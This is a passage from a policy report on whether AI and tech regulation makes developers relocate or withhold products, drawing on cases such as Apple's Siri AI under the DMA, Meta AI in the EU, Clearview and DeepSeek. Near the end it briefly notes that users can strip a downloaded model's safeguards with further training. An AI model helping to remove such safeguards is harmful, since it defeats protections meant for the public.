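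The study covers only a few months after the GDPR took effect, when American venture capital was booming for other reasons. Deals might have recovered later. It also measures money raised, not whether companies moved. The home-market effect should be much weaker between American states, because start-ups in San Francisco and Austin both sell to the whole country from the start. The GDPR also applied to small companies, which the frontier laws mostly exempt.

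None of these studies is about AI. The closest evidence on AI comes from Chappidi and Singh, who used a survey and a review to study why organizations abandon AI systems or never build them. They found legal concerns among the reasons, along with costs, poor data, weak performance and changed priorities, but they did not examine whether anyone built the same system somewhere else. Even a good study of relocation by AI developers would have a small sample. Greenstone had more than a million observations, while there are perhaps a dozen frontier laboratories, and a single decision by one of them could reverse the result.

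### Why the laboratories stay close together

Technology companies have long paid high rents to be near one another. Moretti found in a 2021 study that the ten largest computer science clusters contained about 70 percent of the field's American inventors, and that inventors produced more patents after moving to a bigger cluster. He checked the second finding by studying Rochester, New York, where Kodak declined for reasons unrelated to most other local companies. As Kodak shrank, inventors at those companies became less productive, apparently because there were fewer inventors nearby.

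AI laboratories may not benefit in exactly the same way, since patents are a poor measure of their work. But they compete for a small number of experienced researchers, many of whom already live around San Francisco. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so employers there can easily hire from rivals and lose staff to them. Google has recently lost AI staff to Anthropic and OpenAI.

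A laboratory that announced a move to Texas would therefore risk losing staff to nearby competitors. Some would refuse to move for family reasons, and others would worry about having only one good employer near them in Texas. Suppose 300 resigned and replacing each one cost $1 million in recruitment, pay and delays, for a total of $300 million. If complying with SB 53 cost $20 million a year, which is probably a high estimate for publishing, reporting and protecting staff, the laboratory would need 15 years to recover the loss.

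Clusters can weaken, and if laboratories start to leave the San Francisco area, housing costs could be the cause. Average asking rents there have reached $4,600 a month, Hong reports, and even engineers earning $200,000 a year struggle to live in the city. Remote work or AI systems that do more of the research could also make a large local staff less valuable. A laboratory that needed a hundred people and many rented chips would be far easier to move than one that needs five thousand people.

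### What another state would have to offer

Moving to Texas would save much more per employee than complying with SB 53 would cost. Texas has no personal income tax, while California's top rate is 13.3 percent, so a single engineer earning $500,000 would save more than $40,000 a year in state tax by moving. The $20 million compliance cost in the example above comes to less than $4,000 per employee at a company with Anthropic's staff of about 5,300. The laboratories have not moved their researchers for the tax saving, so it would be odd if they moved them to avoid the smaller compliance cost.

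Developers might still move to avoid a rule that imposed a burden money can't easily offset, such as a mandatory wait before they could use a new model internally. Founders with no staff yet would be easier to attract. A state hoping to attract both groups would have to persuade them that its rules would stay light after an accident, and Arizona's treatment of Uber in 2018 suggests they should doubt such a promise.

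## Whether companies give up markets, and how large a market must be to hold them

None of the leading American developers has left the EU altogether to escape its rules, although Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might. Instead they have held back particular models and features, often for a few months, and kept selling everything else.

### How often AI models reach Europe late

The best count of delayed and withheld releases is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these models in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with their American releases. Meta did so most often, for about 26 percent of its models in the EU.

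GovAI found 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially for training on personal data and for models that handle images, audio or video. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing or poor support for European languages. GovAI had to infer these causes from public sources, often the companies' own explanations, and a company whose product isn't ready has an incentive to blame regulation.

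The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study's data end. Any effect of the newer EU laws may not have appeared yet, as Markeviciute (2026) points out in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model available. The exception GovAI describes is Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU as a web app 71 days after its American release in March 2024. Software developers there could use it through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. The wait ended when Anthropic opened its chatbot website to the EU, so the obstacle was probably the consumer service, not the model. OpenAI's video generator Sora took a little longer to arrive, from December 2024 to the end of February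 2025.

Delays have become less common, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that the companies have become more commercial and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to them.

A survey by ACT, a trade group for app developers that has received much of its funding from Apple, found a worse situation. Six in ten small technology firms in the EU and UK reported delayed access to frontier models. The two results can both be true, because a firm that had waited for only one model could report a delay.

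GovAI's comparison found that British users waited less often than EU users, even though the UK has about 69 million people and the EU about 450 million. This does not fit well with the idea that companies are more likely to give up small markets than large ones. The UK and EU have nearly the same data protection laws, and GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules.

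### Siri AI on iPhones and on Macs

The most informative recent case involves a competition law, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to make their devices work equally well with rival products and their own. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that the Digital Markets Act would force Apple to let any company's assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate protection. Apple had offered to build an intermediary through which rival assistants could safely get the same capabilities, but it wanted to launch Siri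 AI first and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

The Commission refused Apple's proposal. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called it a request for an 18-month exemption and said that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Both statements can be true, because Apple could lawfully launch Siri AI once rivals had equal access, but it chose to wait rather than give them that access on the Commission's terms.

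European users did get Siri AI on their Macs. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. Apple withheld the same assistant from the same customers only where the interoperability rule applied. This is better evidence that the rule caused Apple's decision than anything in the GovAI data, although it doesn't show that compliance was impossible.

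Some observers think Apple was also bargaining. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman saw the delay as a way to pressure the Commission and expected it to last at least about five more months. CEPA, a think tank, found the same suspicion among European policymakers when Google, Apple and Meta held back earlier AI products. The companies replied that they were being prudent. According to trend's *KI-Siri* (2026), Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said in December that the company still wanted to offer Siri AI to everyone, but the assistant remained unavailable on European iPhones.

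Apple eventually released some of the features it had earlier delayed in the EU, but not all of them. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple Intelligence, the company's first set of AI features, reached Americans in October 2024 and EU iPhone users in April 2025. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025) lists other delayed features, including live translation through Apple's earphones and control of an iPhone from a Mac. Live translation arrived in the EU in December 2025, but the Mac feature was still unavailable there in June 2026.

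Europe brings in nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. The EU's share is lower, because Apple's accounts count India, the Middle East and Africa as part of Europe. Apple risked far less than the EU's share, because it kept selling iPhones without the new assistant and stood to lose only the sales the assistant would have added.

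A government therefore has less leverage than the size of its market suggests when a company can drop a single feature instead of leaving the market. But some DMA duties apply to the iPhone itself, such as the duty to allow other companies' app stores. Apple complains about those duties at length in its 2025 statement but has complied, because the alternative was to stop selling iPhones in the EU.

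Google faces a similar duty and is in a weaker position to refuse. The Commission has ordered it to give rival assistants access to Android by 2027, according to a legal blog published by Wolters Kluwer. To refuse, Google would have to take its own assistant, Gemini, away from the many Europeans who already use it on their phones, whereas Apple withheld Siri AI from people who had never had it.

### Products that came back changed

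A company can also suspend a service while it makes changes to comply with an order. At the end of March 2023 the data protection authority in Italy, a country of 59 million people, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more fully, asking users to confirm their age and giving people a form to object to the use of their data in training. OpenAI offered the form across the EU, so the Italian order changed the product for a much larger market than Italy.

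Some Italians also got around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

Meta's case took much longer. It launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in 2023. In March 2024 it told Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, that it planned to train its models on Europeans' public posts, according to the regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The regulator asked it to wait, and Meta paused both the training and the assistant's European launch. In July 2024 Meta said it would also withhold from the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. It blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

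Meta AI reached Europe in March 2025, limited at first to text, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta AI coming to Europe months on from DPC request* (2025). A spokesperson quoted by Business Today (2025) said Meta had not trained the model on "first-party data from users in the EU", meaning their activity on Meta's apps. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025. But it withheld its newest multimodal models from the EU, and TestingCatalog's *Meta limits AI features in EU over Llama 4 licensing* reports that their license excluded entities domiciled there.

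The Irish regulator said in May 2025 that its discussions had led several companies to add safeguards before they launched in the EU. Some of the delays GovAI counted were therefore time spent making products acceptable, which is what a deployment rule is meant to do. GovAI did not try to assess whether the safeguards were worth an 18-month wait for Meta AI.

### One kind of rule in four smaller markets

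Comparing similar rules in different places helps separate the effect of market size from the effect of cost. Several governments have tried to make Google and Meta pay news publishers whose articles appear on their services. These are deployment rules, though not AI laws, and the companies could escape them by removing news.

| Market | Population | What happened to the rule | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
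| Canada | 40 million | Became law in June 2023 | Removed news in August 2023 | Agreed to pay C$100 million a year |
| California | 39 million | Legislators dropped the bill in August 2024 | Threatened to remove news | Removed links for some users as a test, then agreed to help pay for a journalism fund |
| Australia | 26 million | Became law in 2021, after late changes | Removed news for about a week, then signed deals with publishers | Threatened to withdraw its search engine, then signed deals |
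| New Zealand | 5 million | Government put the bill on hold | Opposed the bill | Threatened to stop linking to news |

Population explains little here. Meta gave up news in Canada but brought it back in Australia, which has fewer people, after the Australian government amended its law to make it easier for companies with voluntary deals to avoid compulsory arbitration over prices. Google kept news in Canada under the same law that MetaDropped it to avoid. News matters a great deal to a search engine, while Meta said it made up less than 3 percent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Meta also lost little by dropping news, because Canadians kept using Facebook.

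California's market is about as large as Canada's, but the legislature never found out whether Meta would have carried out its threat. New Zealand's experience fits the idea that small countries have less leverage, but the government held back before Google had to act, so the case is evidence more about threats than about withdrawal.

### When a larger market helps

Whether size helps depends on how much of a rule's cost is fixed and how much rises with the number of users.

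If a developer earns a yearly profit of v per resident in a market of n people, and complying costs a fixed F plus c per resident, it stays when nv is greater than F + nc, so n must exceed F / (v − c). With a hypothetical profit of $2 per resident and a fixed cost of $20 million, the market would need more than 10 million people even if c were zero.

- If c is zero, the market needs 10 million people. California, New York and Illinois would keep the product, and New Zealand would lose it.
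- If c is $1, the market needs 20 million people. Illinois would lose the product too, and New York, with just under 20 million, would be on the line.
- If c is $2 or more, no market is large enough, not even the EU.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act can impose a high cost per person. It requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's face or voice print, and lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless one. A feature that scanned a million residents without consent could cost a company $1 billion. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case.

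Several companies withhold features or products from Illinois as a result. Google's home cameras don't recognize familiar faces there, and Sony doesn't sell its robot dog in the state. When Amazon's Ring introduced face recognition for doorbells in December 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, all of which have biometric laws. Consent is especially hard to get for a doorbell camera, because it films visitors who haven't agreed to it.

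Texas has about 31 million people, more than twice as many as Illinois, but its size was not enough to keep the feature available there. Still, none of these companies stopped doing business in either state. In 2021, Facebook shut down its face recognition system worldwide, citing concerns about the technology and unclear rules. The Illinois settlement may have contributed, but the company didn't say so.

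New York's BitLicense, a 2015 rule, applied to cryptocurrency businesses that served New Yorkers, wherever they were based. Its costs were mostly fixed, and the exchange Bitstamp estimated that an application cost about $100,000, including lawyers and staff time. At least ten companies, including Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving the state that summer. Circle and Coinbase stayed and eventually received licenses.

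New York was the same size for all of these companies, so they chose differently because its customers were worth more to some than to others, and because some minded the rule more. ShapeShift, which also left, objected on principle to collecting its customers' personal details, so money alone wouldn't have changed its decision.

The same sorting happened on a much larger scale after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half over the following quarters.

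Most of the apps that left had few users, so the public lost little when they disappeared. The missing launches mattered more, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. The economists modeled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and estimated that the law would eventually reduce both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. They did not put a value on the privacy people gained. The result also depends heavily on timing, and Google was removing many bad apps from its store in the same years, so the GDPR may not be responsible for the whole effect.

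So even a market of 450 million people does not keep a developer that earns almost nothing from it. Frontier developers earn a great deal from their markets, and they should stay in any sizable state whose rules cost as little to comply with as today's frontier laws. A law that made developers pay for each user, or exposed them to damages for each person affected, could lead them to withdraw products even from California.

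Small European firms can't use withdrawal in the same way, because the regulated market is their home market. They are more likely to change their products. More than a third of the European and British developers in the ACT survey had removed or downgraded features to comply. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports a similar share for European developers, with 60 percent having made no such changes.

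### Whether companies follow the EU's rules elsewhere

The policy researcher Alex Engler predicted in 2022 that companies would follow only parts of the AI Act outside Europe. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he went through the draft by type of system:

- AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and cars. Engler expected a clear Brussels effect, because manufacturers save money by running one production line. But foreign companies and governments would help shape the technical standards, so the EU would not be setting them alone.
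- AI that makes decisions about people, such as hiring software. An international platform like LinkedIn would find it hard to run its algorithms differently for Europeans. A firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client could easily follow the Act only for its European clients.
- Chatbots that must identify themselves as machines. Website owners would probably add the notice for everyone, since it costs almost nothing. Phone apps already come in national versions, so their owners might add it only in Europe.

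Apple's conduct fits his distinction between production lines and code. After the EU required phones to have a standard charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide in 2023, more than a year before the deadline. But when the DMA required it to allow other app stores, Apple did so only in the EU, and later in Japan, which had passed a similar law.

Engler was writing about a draft that lacked the final rules for general-purpose models. Nobody seems to have measured how far developers have applied those rules outside the EU since they took effect in August 2025. The closest evidence concerns whether developers comply at all. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin looked for the public summaries of training data that the Act requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that many were very hard to find and that the lab came across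 some only by accident.

People everywhere can read these summaries and the safety frameworks that companies publish under the EU's Code of Practice, just as they can read the frameworks published for California. The Centre for Future Generations lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign. Several signatories had safety frameworks before the Code existed, and its drafters drew on them. When a company's worldwide practice matches the Code, it may be because the drafters borrowed from that company.

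Meta's experience partly contradicts Josephson's view that developers can't divide training data by region. Meta knows which country its users live in, so it could leave EU users' posts out of training.

Companies also restrict products in places where the law does not apply. Meta AI's text-only version went to 41 European countries, according to *Meta AI is rolling out in Europe after all*, and at least 14 of those are outside the EU. OpenAI held Sora back from Switzerland as well as the EU. A small country next to a large regulated market may therefore have to wait for a product even if its own law would allow it.

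### Developers with nothing in the territory

Clearview AI neither obeyed the law nor left the market in a way that satisfied European regulators, a possibility not considered so far. The New York company collected billions of photographs from the internet, including pictures of Europeans, and sells a face search service, mainly to American police.

Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million when the company didn't comply, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total about €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company says that it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. A British tribunal rejected a similar argument in October 2025, holding that UK data protection law did cover Clearview's activities. Such a ruling doesn't ensure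 payment, however, since American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines.

Illinois, with 12.7 million people, had more success against Clearview than the EU did with 450 million. To settle a lawsuit under the state's biometric law, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement in a separate class action, giving the people in Clearview's photographs a claim to 23 percent of the company's value, a share then estimated at about $52 million. Clearview had to take these cases seriously because its assets and customers were in the United States.

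The EU could still keep Clearview from gaining European customers. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service. Such fines protect Europeans from searches by their own police but leave their photographs in Clearview's database.

DeepSeek had more to lose in Europe than Clearview did, because its chatbot was already popular there. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and on January 30 the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. People who already had the app could often keep using it.

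DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea, which has 52 million people. The company suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request and resumed them in April after changing its privacy policy. It also later dealt with Italy's competition authority, which closed a case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers can be false. A developer with no presence in a country may therefore cooperate to keep or regain customers there, even if nobody can seize its assets.

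### Models that anyone can download

Italy's order applied to DeepSeek's own service. Italians could still download the weights of the same model or use it through Perplexity, an American company that ran a copy on its own servers.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with a little further training. License terms offer limited help. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit ban. Meta's exclusion of European companies has the same weakness, because it deters a bank in Frankfurt that fears a lawsuit but not an anonymous programmer who finds a copy online.

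| What a government can do | Against a chatbot the developer runs | Against weights people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Fine the developer | Works if it has local assets or wants local sales | The same, but the copies remain |
| Have app stores remove the app | Stops most new installations on phones | No effect |
| Block the website | Stops casual users, but others can get around the block | No effect on existing copies |
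| Have hosting sites remove the files | No effect | Slows new downloads |
| Regulate local businesses that use the model | Works | Works for businesses, but hardly for private individuals |

The most useful time to regulate a downloadable model is before its release. Özcan and colleagues note that because these models are hard to monitor, the EU's Code relies on earlier safeguards and on documentation for the companies that will use the models. A developer that also sells something in Europe, such as a paid version of the model, may take those steps to keep its access to the market. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a possible future in which developers of open models adopt more responsible release practices partly for this reason.

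That is plausible for a company like Mistral, which is based in Paris and sells to European businesses. It is much less plausible for a developer that gives its model away and wants nothing from the European market. Such a developer could ignore the Act, and Europeans would still have access to its model.
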